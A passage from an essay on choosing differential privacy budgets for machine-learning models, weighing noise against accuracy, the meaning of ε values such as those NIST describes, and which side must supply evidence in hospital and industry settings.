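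The people whom the noise protects may also depend on the model's accuracy. A patient may be harmed more by a model that misses her relapse than by a small risk that someone identifies her record. The argument for less noise is strongest for small datasets, where a privacy budget near 1 can require so much noise that the model is useless.

The two sides are closer in practice than in theory, because many projects that adopt differential privacy choose budgets too large to guarantee that membership stays hidden. In a blog post, NIST calls values of ε below 5 conservative and says growing experience shows that values from 5 to 20 give robust protection in a variety of settings. Yet at ε = 5, the general formula allows an attacker to infer membership with up to 99.3 per cent accuracy. Such budgets may well stop realistic attacks, but that would be because real attackers know less than the worst-case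 attacker, or because the noise protects better than ε alone suggests. A project that relies on either reason is already making assumptions about the threat, and should state them.

The remaining disagreement is over who must provide evidence. If protecting membership is the default, a project must show that participation is harmless and that the sensitive fields are hard to guess before it uses a larger privacy budget. If the choice depends on the realistic threat, critics must show that a plausible attacker could do harm. The first rule suits hospitals and other organisations whose participants cannot check the assumptions and would suffer if those assumptions were wrong. The battery makers can judge the risks to their own recipes and withdraw if they disagree, so they need a default less.
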